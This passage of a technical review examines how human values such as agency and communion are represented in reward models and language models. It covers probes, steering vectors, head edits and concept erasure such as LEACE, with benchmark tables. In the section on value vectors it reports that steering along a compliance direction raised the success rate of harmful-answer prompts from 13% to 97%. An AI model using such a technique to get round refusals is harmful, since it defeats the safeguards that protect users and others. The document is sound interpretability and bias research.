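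The definition of expressing a value also matters. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a language model to rate answers for values and instructs it to ignore mentions of a value's name. An answer that says "this supports benevolence" gets a low rating unless it recommends caring for someone. A similar rule would help when looking for value directions in reward models, because a direction that responds only to words about friendship couldn't explain why the difference between Gemma- and Llama-based reward models reverses on the "worst thing" prompts.

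Finally, the researcher should test the direction on prompts not used to estimate it and compare it with a baseline that could succeed without detecting the value. Mehrafarin and Konstas build such a baseline by shuffling the labels among hidden states at the same position in the text and fitting new probes. For Llama, these control probes had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.84 for the real ones. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. For agency, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels among answers of similar length and tone.

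### Difference of means against sparse autoencoders

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these methods. It covers 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. Methods that needed labels had 144 training examples per concept. The researchers tested whether each method could detect the concept in new text and whether its direction could steer the model into writing about it. A language model rated the steered text on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 2.

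| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference of means were equally good at detection, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well, as one would expect if the probe's weights partly serve to cancel noise. None of the three methods worked nearly as well as asking the model to include the concept.

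Much of the sparse autoencoder's poor detection came from its automatically generated feature labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples instead of the labels to pick a feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve.

The word-counting result suggests that a probe for values may score well just by detecting vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words in the text, and not the network's hidden states, reached 0.914. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples while the Gemma models wrote most of the negative ones, so a classifier could partly succeed by telling the two writers apart. An agency probe could likewise do very well by detecting words like "success" and "ambition". To show that the probe detects more than vocabulary, researchers would have to show that it beats a word-counting classifier on answers that express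 agency in other words.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench understates the performance of sparse autoencoders. They matched features to topics using the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. On several forums, features chosen this way steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. Prompting also scored higher with these tags than with AxBench's concepts, probably because tags such as "baseball" are simpler, so better features may not explain all of the improvement. Baseball is also a very different steering target from a value such as agency. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see it mainly as a research tool.

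Their paper also applies Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns to autoencoders. The encoder's vector for a feature is a filter, which detects the feature, while the decoder's vector is closer to a pattern. Someone who wants to remove an agency feature from a reward model should therefore use the decoder's vector.

The detection results apply to reward models more naturally than the steering results do. Steering can make a reward model less accurate, which AxBench doesn't measure. Loss of fluency isn't a concern because a reward model writes no text.

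### Values in language models

Most work on values in language models uses Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, including achievement, power, benevolence and self-direction. The theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether values are readable. They combined three datasets of texts that people or models had labelled with Schwartz's values and converted the labels to a common format. They then fitted a linear probe with ten outputs to the hidden state at the last token in each of three models, Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

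| Model | Best layer | AUROC | F1 | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Given one text that expresses a value and one that doesn't, the probe scores the first higher about five times in six. The Spearman correlation measures how well the probe's scores reproduce the order of the labelled strengths. F1 combines precision (the share of texts the probe flags that express the value) with recall (the share of texts expressing the value that it flags). The values are clearly readable, but a probe with an F1 of about 0.6 makes many mistakes on individual texts. Making the model almost nine times larger barely improved the results.

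Some of the errors must come from the labels. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) describes a different dataset, of news articles and political manifestos, in which 66 annotators marked passages that expressed values. Their agreement was 0.486 overall and ranged from 0.34 to 0.68 across languages, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. A probe can't be expected to agree with labels much better than people agree with each other, which is a reason to build matched answers for agency and communion instead of relying on existing annotations.

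Values were most readable very near the end of both Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and the 70B model, which has 80. This is encouraging for reward models because a reward head takes its input close to those layers.

Liscio and colleagues then used the probe to follow conversations about dilemmas. Without steering, all three models leaned towards universalism over power and self-direction over security. When the researchers steered a model one way while a simulated user pushed the other way, the side that matched the model's original leaning usually prevailed. Steering effects that looked strong at first often faded or reversed within ten turns. Adding a difference-of-means vector to the hidden states led to less reversal than prompting, but made the conversation less coherent in one of the two directions. Steering along a readable value direction can therefore have only a weak effect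 on behaviour or reduce coherence.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* gives stronger evidence that value directions have effects. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected 26,334 real user questions that touch on Schwartz's values and had language models answer them under two conditions. In the "intrinsic" condition, the system prompt was empty, so any values expressed were the model's own. In the "prompted" condition, the system prompt told the model to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value, and the difference of means between the two groups gave a vector for each value, layer and condition.

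Adding these vectors to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed its answers to a standard values questionnaire. On a six-point scale, the score for the target value rose by an average of 1.74 points with the intrinsic vectors and 2.21 with the prompted ones. These averages cover ten values and five languages, although the vectors came only from English text. When the model answered in its own words, the effect was smaller, about one point on a ten-point scale. The researchers used the strongest steering that lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by fewer than five points. For most developers, steering a reward model would not be worth losing close to five points of accuracy.

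The vectors also reproduce part of Schwartz's circle of values. Han and colleagues extracted what the intrinsic and prompted vectors had in common and found that two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among the ten values. Related values clustered together much as Schwartz's theory predicts. The theory places benevolence opposite achievement, which is its closest equivalent to the contrast between communion and agency.

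The match is imperfect because Christian and colleagues' agency list combines values from different parts of Schwartz's circle. "Freedom", the word that best separates Llama from Gemma, belongs to self-direction, which Schwartz's theory groups under openness to change. Success and status belong to achievement and power, under self-enhancement. If reward models organise values as Qwen does, agency may be spread over at least two directions, and removing an achievement direction could leave the preference for freedom mostly intact.

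Han and colleagues also traced the vectors to individual neurons whose output weights point towards them. Some neurons contributed to the part that the intrinsic and prompted vectors share, and others to only one kind of vector. Amplifying the shared neurons often increased value expression more than amplifying the others. The neurons specific to intrinsic achievement responded to personal projects, effort and overcoming setbacks, even in text that didn't name the value. The neurons specific to prompted values responded more to explicit keywords.

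One of their findings matters for building an agency vector. For each value, they subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48, so prompting adds something that has little to do with the particular value, apparently a general tendency to comply with instructions. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B along the average of these directions, the success rate of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers rose from 13% to 97% on one benchmark.

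A researcher who compares answers prompted to be agentic with unprompted answers may get a direction that mixes agency with compliance. In a reward model trained to penalise harmful answers, removing that direction could change how the model scores refusals. Comparing answers prompted for agency with answers prompted for communion should cancel much of the compliance component, because both sets share it. With a reward model, scoring the finished answers without the system prompts that produced them would be better still.

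### Preference directions in reward models

Reward models have had less attention. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched reward models' hidden states for directions without deciding in advance what they should mean. For each of about 550,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each component can replace the usual reward head.

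They tested the first 100 components in two reward models, one built on Gemma 2B and the other on Llama 3 8B. One of their benchmarks contains pairs in which a specific quality decides which response is better. The table compares the accuracy of a single trained reward head with that of the best component for each quality:

| Quality | Gemma, trained head | Gemma, best component | Llama, trained head | Llama, best component |
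|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 | 0.719 | 0.899 |
| Storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 | 0.838 | 0.912 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.940 | 0.964 |
| Humour | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.893 | 0.952 |

The Gemma-based model's hidden states clearly contain information about humour that its trained reward head makes little use of. But the best components' scores are inflated, because Luo and colleagues picked those components from 100 candidates using the same pairs they tested them on. With about 80 pairs per quality, the best of 100 components guessing at random would score roughly 65%. Chance can't explain a score of 96%, but it probably accounts for some of the smaller gains.

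The components also don't correspond one-to-one with qualities. In the Gemma-based model, one component was best for humour and joint best for user-friendliness, and another was best for both storytelling and creativity.

Random directions also did surprisingly well. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues combined 100 reward heads, using five example pairs to weight them. In the Gemma-based model, the principal components averaged 90.0% across the five qualities, one version of the random heads averaged 84.8%, and the single trained head averaged 71.4%. If weighted random directions can be used to read humour and creativity that well, success at reading a quality doesn't show that the researcher has found a special direction for it.

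The theoretical argument for using principal components is weak. Luo and colleagues link them to preference training by approximating the training loss near zero and removing the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. But that average is the most obvious candidate for a preference direction. Without it, the approximate loss favours the direction with the least variation, whereas the first principal component is the direction with the most. The case for the method is therefore empirical, and rests on the first component matching the trained head's overall accuracy on RewardBench in both models. This may be because training had already spread the hidden states out along the reward direction.

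ArmoRM, the Llama-based reward model that Murthy and colleagues used in their study of honesty and kindness, was designed with named directions. It has 19 heads with labels such as "helpfulness", "honesty" and "verbosity", each a linear readout of the same final hidden state. A small network sets each head's weight for a given prompt. An informal audit tested whether the heads measure what their labels name by checking how often each one scored the preferred response higher. A head passed if it did so in at least 65% of pairs and the difference was statistically significant.

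On 800 pairs from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, only the readability head passed. The safety head was right 52% of the time and the helpfulness head 43%. On RewardBench, 17 heads passed. On ordinary pairs from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, 18 passed and only the readability head failed.

The hh-rlhf result is weaker evidence against the heads than it appears. Some heads that failed, such as depth at 61%, were still above chance. The sample also mixed pairs in which annotators chose the more helpful response with pairs in which they chose the less harmful one. Refusing a dangerous request is often less harmful and less helpful, so a good helpfulness head should sometimes give the annotators' choice the lower score. On HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, the audit found that the verbosity head was right 95% of the time, up from 39% on hh-rlhf. An agency direction could likewise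 fail on general preference data but work well on pairs that differ mainly in agency.

ArmoRM's heads also show why perpendicular directions aren't enough for a clean edit. The 19 weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, yet the scores for safety and honesty had a correlation of 0.86. The covariance between two readouts is w₁ᵀCw₂, where C is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and this can be large even when w₁·w₂ is zero. Safe responses in the sample also tended to be honest, and the hidden states reflected that.

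The audit's probes predicted from the hidden state whether each head's score was above its median, with 74% to 92% accuracy. This is weak evidence that ArmoRM represents honesty or safety, because each head's score is a linear function of the hidden state and a linear probe was bound to find it.

### From language models to reward models

A value direction in a language model will probably survive in a reward model built on it. The reward model starts with the same weights in every layer below the head, and if preference pairs contain as little information about values as *Value Drifts* suggests, training is unlikely to change the value directions much.

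But reward training does reorganise hidden states. Luo and colleagues repeated their experiment with Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned language model that had never been trained as a reward model. Its principal components averaged 79.6% on the five qualities, compared with 90.0% for the much smaller Gemma-based reward model. The gap was wider for random heads, which averaged 63.0% in the language model and 84.8% in the reward model. Reward training seems to make the qualities people judge responses on more prominent, so even a random direction picks up some of them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models also differ in size and generation. It also covers qualities rewarded in preference data, such as humour, and agency may not be one of them.

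Han and colleagues averaged hidden states over every token of an answer, and their vectors steered best in the middle layers, whereas a reward head uses the hidden state of one token in the last layer. A direction found in the middle layers may have changed by the last layer, or later layers may have combined it with other information. Estimating a direction in the base model and applying it to the reward model without refitting would show whether it still represents the same value.

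A value that remains readable may still have no effect on the score. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar failure in language models. A linear probe could identify from the hidden states which of two things causes the other, but the models' yes-or-no answers did not reflect this.

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes that could often predict from a hidden state whether it would lead to the right answer, even on types of task not used in training. But steering Llama 3.1 8B along a direction averaged over all the questions in a task left its accuracy unchanged at 46%. Directions made separately for each question raised it to 85%, although building them required knowing which hidden states led to the right answer. An agency direction averaged over hundreds of prompts might likewise be easy to read in every answer but have little effect when used to edit the model.

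A probe for agency could be almost perfect in a reward model's last layer, but if the direction it finds is perpendicular to the reward head's weights, moving a hidden state along that direction won't change the score.

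## How does a direction change the reward score?

With a linear reward head, a direction's direct contribution to the score is the head's weight on that direction multiplied by how far the response's final hidden state lies along it. Removing the direction from the final hidden state therefore has the same effect on the score as removing it from the head's weights. The same algebra suggests that a plain communion direction can't explain the value gap by itself, because the gap reverses between "greatest thing" and "worst thing" prompts.

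### What the head takes from a direction

Any hidden state h is the sum of a part along a unit direction v and a remainder h⊥ perpendicular to v:

h = (v·h)v + h⊥

Putting this into r = w·h + b gives

r = (w·v)(v·h) + w·h⊥ + b

The direction v directly contributes (w·v)(v·h) to the reward score. Only v·h varies between responses, because w·v is fixed for a given reward model. If w·v is zero, v contributes nothing directly, even if it is easy to read from h.

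The formula is exact only if h is the vector that the head receives. As Nadaf (2026) notes in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the internals of reward models, these models normalise the last layer's output before passing it to the head. Therefore, h should be the normalised output.

A direction can correlate with the score without contributing to it directly. Suppose agentic answers tend to be more blunt and the head gives blunt answers higher scores. Agentic answers will then score higher on average, even if the head gives no weight to the vector that a probe uses to detect agency. Ablating that vector would not change the bias.

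The difference of means doesn't have this problem. Let δ be that difference, agentic minus communal, before scaling to length one. Then

w·δ = average score of agentic answers − average score of communal answers

If w·δ is zero, the two groups have the same average score. The identity also means that w·δ contains no information beyond the scores. With the hidden states, we can also measure the angle between δ and the directions for other things the head rewards, such as accuracy. This angle affects how much damage an edit would do.

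Nadaf computed the cosine similarity between w and six concept directions in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the ten reward models in Christian and colleagues' sample. The similarities ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. Confidence was also positive, at 0.261, even though it is close to the opposite of hedging. The directions probably share something that the head rewards, such as a general difference between better and worse answers. An agency direction could share it too, and its w·v would then overstate how much the model rewards agency.

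### Ablation and head editing are the same operation

To ablate v with strength α, an editor replaces h with h − α(v·h)v. The new score, leaving out the constant b, is

w·(h − α(v·h)v) = w·h − α(w·v)(v·h) = (w − α(w·v)v)·h

The left side edits the hidden states, and the right side edits the head. Both give the same score for every input. Fein and colleagues edit the hidden states, while Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit the head and extend the method to several directions. Editing the head is more convenient because it changes one stored vector and adds no computation when the model runs.

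For example, in three dimensions, let v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and w = (1, 2, −1), so w·v = 2.2. Answer A has the hidden state (1, 2, 0), and answer B has (2, 0, −1).

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Position along v (v·h) | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Contribution of v | 4.84 | 2.64 |
| Contribution of everything else | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Original score | 5 | 3 |
| Score after ablation with α = 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
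| Score after ablation with α = 2 | −4.68 | −2.28 |

A originally beats B by 2 points. The direction v gives A an advantage of 2.2, and everything else gives B an advantage of 0.2, so removing v makes B win by 0.2. The edited head is w − 2.2v = (−0.32, 0.24, −1), and applying it to the original hidden states gives the same scores, 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B. The new ranking is an improvement only if B was the better answer. If v stands for agency and A was also the more accurate answer, the edit has introduced a mistake.

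After an edit of strength α, the head's weight on v is (1 − α)(w·v). At α = 0.5 the direction contributes half as much to the score as before, and at α = 1 it contributes nothing. Above 1 the sign reverses, and at α = 2 the model penalises the direction as strongly as it used to reward it.

Overshooting can make sense when the target is a fault. HARVE targets tricks such as citing fake authorities, and its selected strengths range from 1.10 to 2.50. At 2.50, the head penalises the targeted directions 1.5 times as strongly as it originally rewarded them. Applied to a value, the same strength would replace one bias with another. If v pointed from communion to agency, a model that had favoured agentic answers would favour communal answers even more strongly.

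If v points along δ and α is 1, the edited head satisfies w′·δ = 0, so the two groups used to estimate δ end up with exactly the same average score. This would happen with any two groups of answers, even answers about cats and dogs, so closing the average gap on the data used to build the edit is no evidence that the researcher has found a value direction.

For an attribute that comes in degrees, the covariance between the hidden state and the attribute's strength can replace δ. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the head along such a covariance. At full strength, the edit makes the score uncorrelated with the measured attribute on the data used to estimate the direction.

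### Adding the same vector to every answer

Steering adds the same vector t to every final hidden state, so it changes every answer's score by the same amount, w·t. In the example above, adding 2v raises both scores by 4.4, to 9.4 and 7.4, and A still wins by 2 points. Ablation, by contrast, can change the ranking because it subtracts more from the scores of answers whose hidden states lie further along v.

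Such a shift would not affect a language model trained on the scores either. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the full version of the idealised RLHF formula, which divides by a sum over all possible answers, so a constant added to every reward cancels. The shift would matter only to someone using a fixed cutoff, for example to discard training data that scores below zero.

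Adding multiples of any vector, even a random one, at the end of a network with a linear head will change the reward along a nearly straight line. This makes some steering results less informative than they look. Nadaf added multiples of each concept direction to the hidden states of the Skywork model and found that the reward changed along an almost perfectly straight line, which Nadaf takes as a strong signal that the model represents the concept as a linear direction. But the vectors seem to have been added at the end of the network. In that case, the slope should be proportional to the cosine similarity between the concept direction and w, and for all six concepts it is between 2.8 and 3 times the cosine.

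Adding the vector at an earlier layer can change the ranking of answers, because the later layers are nonlinear and may affect each answer differently. Even the final normalisation can do this. In a simplified example, normalisation divides a vector by its length, and the head is w = (1, 0). If answer A is (3, 4) and answer B is (1, 1) before normalisation, their scores after it are 0.60 and 0.71. Adding (0, −3) to both gives (3, 1) and (1, −2), and the scores become 0.95 and 0.45. A now ranks above B, even though the added vector is perpendicular to w.

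w·v predicts the effect of a change at the final hidden state, but not the effect of the same change several layers earlier. Nadaf tried to measure how much the two effects differ. The final hidden state before normalisation is a sum of contributions from every layer, and multiplying each by w shows how much it adds directly to the score. Nadaf replaced a component's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected one, and compared the effect with these direct contributions.

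For one pair of answers in the Skywork model, the last layer's feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) had the largest direct contribution, at 5.60, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the output of the first layer's feed-forward block had the largest effect, at 30.31. Across three pairs, the average rank correlation between direct contribution and the effect of replacement was −0.26.

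Some of this disagreement is probably an artefact. Nadaf attributes it to redundancy, in which other parts of the network make up for a missing component. Redundancy can't explain the disagreement at the last feed-forward block, because only the normalisation and the head come after it. The two answers usually differ in length, and the software replaces outputs only over the length they share. When the rejected answer is shorter, the last token of the preferred answer, which the head reads, keeps its original output in that block. The general warning is still sound, since a change in the first layer passes through the whole network, but the size of the disagreement is uncertain.

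### Why a plain communion direction can't explain the reversal

The value gap between Gemma- and Llama-based reward models reverses when the question is about the worst thing instead of the greatest. The argument below is inferred from that published result and the algebra of linear heads, and nobody appears to have tested it on hidden states.

Let c be +1 for a communal answer and −1 for an agentic one, and let p be +1 for a "greatest thing" prompt and −1 for a "worst thing" prompt. Suppose that the final hidden state encodes c along one direction and p along another, with nothing that depends on the combination. A fixed linear head can then only produce a score of the form

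r = a·c + d·p + constant

The communal answer's advantage over the agentic one is 2a under both prompts. A Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model may have different values of a, but the difference between the two models' advantages is also the same under both prompts, so it can't reverse when the prompt changes.

A reversal requires a term proportional to the product c·p, which is +1 when "love" is given as the greatest thing and −1 when it is given as the worst. A linear head can't multiply c by p, so the earlier layers must compute the product. The final hidden state therefore contains a feature that combines the answer with the prompt, such as how well the answer suits the question.

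Suppose a model places "love" at 2 and "freedom" at 1 along a "suits the question" direction when the prompt asks for the greatest thing, and at −2 and −1 when it asks for the worst. A head that reads only this direction will prefer "love" in the first case and "freedom" in the second. A probe might also find a direction that tracks communion the same way under both prompts, but ablating it would not change the score because the head doesn't read it. Ablating the "suits the question" direction would remove the bias, but also much of the model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

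Since the head has no inherited leaning, preference training may point it towards a measure of answer quality that the base model already computes, and on which Llama and Gemma place "love" and "freedom" differently. The bias would then lie in how earlier layers place the words, and the head would only pass it on, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to remove the value gap by editing the head. This possibility fits what Christian and colleagues found in the base models, whose word probabilities show the same reversal.

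The argument has several assumptions:

- The head is the same for every prompt. This is not true of all ten models that Christian and colleagues tested. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, weights its heads differently for each prompt, and two models that use the method of *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) have a gating network that does the same. A fourth model, URM, may have one too, since Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, allow for either a gating layer or fixed weights. In gated models the effective w changes with the prompt, so w·v could change sign.
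- The reversal also occurs among the models with fixed heads. The published statistics pool all ten.
- Ranks behave like scores. Christian and colleagues compared the median ranks of words, and a word's rank also depends on how the model scores the other words.

The result also concerns the gap between two families of models. This gap would reverse even if only the Gemma-based models combined the answer with the prompt and the Llama-based ones had a fixed preference. So the argument shows that at least one family must combine the answer with the prompt, but not that both do.

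*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a parallel result in a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to true and false affirmative sentences separated true from false in new affirmative sentences with an AUROC of 0.981. On negated sentences its AUROC was 0.079, meaning it ranked the false sentence above the true one in about 92% of pairs. Averaging the directions for affirmative and negated sentences gave a general truth direction, which reached an AUROC of 0.954 on negated sentences.

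The same calculation would be informative in a reward model. Let δ₊ be the communal-minus-agentic difference of means on "greatest thing" prompts, and δ₋ the same difference on "worst thing" prompts. Their sum gives the direction that tracks communion the same way under both prompts, and δ₊ − δ₋ gives the direction that reverses between them. The sum is the useful direction for truth, but δ₊ − δ₋ probably matters more to the score for the value gap. Multiplying each by w would show how much it contributes to a model's preference.

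*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) provides evidence that language models compute combined quantities of this kind. It studied how two models determine whether one sentence follows from another when either may contain a negation. Changing the models' internal activations revealed a representation of whether the two sentences agree in polarity, distinct from the polarity of either one. This representation persisted towards the point where the model gives its answer. Whether a reward model does something similar with "greatest" and "worst" is an open question.

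The value differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse, as expected if the direction and the head are both fixed. Sanctity might therefore be an easier first target for a head edit than communion.

### Erasing a concept with the smallest change

Plain ablation is not the gentlest way to remove a concept. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive the edit that prevents any linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing the hidden states as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. They first prove that a concept is linearly undetectable if and only if every group has the same average hidden state. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal in four steps:

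1. Subtract the overall average μ from each hidden state.
2. Rescale the space so that the hidden states vary equally in all directions, which is known as whitening.
3. Find the part of each rescaled hidden state that lies along the concept.
4. Undo the rescaling of that part and subtract it from the original hidden state.

For a concept with two groups, such as agentic and communal answers, and a covariance matrix C that has an inverse, the procedure simplifies to

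h′ = h − δ · [f·(h − μ)] / (f·δ), with f = C⁻¹δ

Here f is a filter and δ is an activation pattern, in the sense Haufe and colleagues use for brain recordings. LEACE uses f to estimate how much of the concept is present, then subtracts that amount of δ. Plain ablation along δ also subtracts a multiple of δ from each hidden state, but it uses δ itself to measure the amount, so it also removes some unrelated variation.

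In Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, the groups differ only in the first channel, and the best filter is (1, 2). Plain ablation turns (h₁, h₂) into (0, h₂). LEACE turns it into (−2h₂, h₂), which keeps the part of the first channel that is predictable from the second. Both make the group averages equal, but LEACE's average squared change is about 18% smaller.

LEACE can also be written as a head edit. Leaving out a constant, the new head is

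w′ = w − [(w·δ) / (f·δ)] f

This also satisfies w′·δ = 0. Both methods therefore close the average score gap on the data used to fit them, but they differ in what else they change.

After LEACE erases a concept, no linear predictor can predict it better than a constant guess, for a broad class of error measures that includes the usual loss for logistic probes. A nonlinear classifier may still detect the concept. This matters little at the last hidden state of a model with a linear head, since nothing nonlinear follows, but it matters more at earlier layers, where the rest of the network could recover the information. To erase a concept from a whole network, Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE one layer at a time, passing the edited hidden states to the next layer before fitting again.

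He, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the edit. They also point out that equal average scores don't rule out differences in pairwise ranking, which is what reward models are used for. Suppose that after an edit four agentic answers score 1, 1, 1 and −3, while every communal answer scores 0. Both groups average 0, but the agentic answer wins three out of four comparisons.

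Retraining can also bring a bias back. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the hidden states that BERT, an older language model, produced for short biographies, then used those states to predict each person's profession. With the original classifier, accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gender gap, a measure of how differently the classifier treated men and women within each profession, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited hidden states, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gender gap rose to 0.158. A developer who erases a value from a reward model and then retrains the head could likewise see that value's influence partly return.

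The gap could return because LEACE equalises the averages for men and women overall, not within each profession. He et al. prove that when a concept is correlated with the task, any edit that makes the concept linearly undetectable both overall and within each task category also destroys the linear signal for the task. They tested LEACE on face images and chest X-rays. In the X-rays, they could still detect which patients with the same diagnosis had a chest tube.

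For agency and communion, the relevant categories are the two kinds of prompt. If the difference between communal and agentic answers reverses exactly between them, then δ₋ = −δ₊, and the average difference across equal numbers of both prompts is zero. LEACE would then erase nothing, even though the values were easy to read under each kind of prompt separately.

TC-LEACE, the alternative from He and colleagues, removes the difference within each category. If applied to the two kinds of prompt, it would remove both δ₊ and δ₋, along with any part of the hidden state that reverses with the question. If the model uses that part to give "love" a low score as an answer to "What is the worst thing ever?", the edit would remove that ability too.

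## Can a single direction be removed without losing accuracy?

Removing a single direction lowers a reward model's accuracy only slightly when the direction represents something simple, such as answer length or a hedging phrase. Fein and colleagues tried this on five reward models, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point. The same method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, because it removed helpful agreement along with the harmful kind. None of these attributes is a value like agency or communion, so these results apply to those values only by analogy.

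### Five reward models and one recipe

Three of the five models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. One is built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other two on Qwen3, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that all models in the series trained on the same 26 million curated preference pairs, so matching results from these three are weaker evidence than matching results from three unrelated models. The fourth model is the Allen Institute for AI's reward model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth, from the OpenAssistant project, dates from 2023 and uses DeBERTa, an older language model. None of the five has a Gemma base, so their results can't be used to compare Llama with Gemma.

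For each attribute, Fein and colleagues wrote contrasting answers, recorded the final-layer hidden state at the last token, and took the difference of means. They then projected that direction out of every hidden state. They used one direction each for length and hedging, four for answer position in multiple-choice questions (one per letter), and three for stated confidence (one per level). They made the directions in each set perpendicular to one another, then removed them in full (α = 1), except in the confidence experiment, where they varied the strength.

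Most of the tests used new questions from the datasets that had supplied the directions. The edit equalises average scores by construction, so a smaller bias on these questions is almost guaranteed. The answers that still score highest after the edit, and the change in accuracy, are more informative.

### Length

The length experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because padding a right answer doesn't make it wrong. Llama 3.1 8B solved each problem many times, and the researchers kept one right and one wrong answer of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). The same model then expanded the right answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should score the right answer above the wrong one as often after the expansion as before it.

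| Model | Accuracy with concise right answers (%) | Accuracy with verbose right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths. Its 83.7% accuracy on verbose answers came from a preference for long text, which the edit removed. The resulting 37-point loss in accuracy is the right outcome because the model could not judge the mathematics even before the edit.

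The four newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to stop them from rewarding verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the strongest bias, and the edit closed about three-quarters of the gap between its two accuracies without reducing its accuracy on concise answers. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, gained 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

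Some of the original penalty may have been reasonable, since a solution that a small model has expanded to nearly three times its length may well be worse. But the test only compares it with a wrong solution, and it is still better than that.

### Hedging

To build the hedging direction, the researchers compared answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with the same answers stated directly. By their standard, a direct right answer should score highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

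Before the edit, the models penalised hedging almost regardless of whether the answer was right. On GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated directly only 0.7% of the time before the edit, but 60.2% of the time after it. In the table below, the hedging penalty is the number of points by which accuracy falls when the right answer includes a hedge, averaged over four datasets. The other columns show how often the direct version of a right answer scored higher than the hedged version on MMLU, a general knowledge test. There are separate columns for questions the reward model gets right when no answer is hedged and questions it gets wrong.

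| Model | Hedging penalty (points) | Direct version wins, model right (%) | Direct version wins, model wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 64.1 → 58.3 | 48.6 → 39.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 99.5 → 62.7 | 95.4 → 41.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 99.8 → 69.6 | 98.7 → 49.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 95.8 → 75.1 | 82.3 → 40.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 99.7 → 65.4 | 98.6 → 33.7 |

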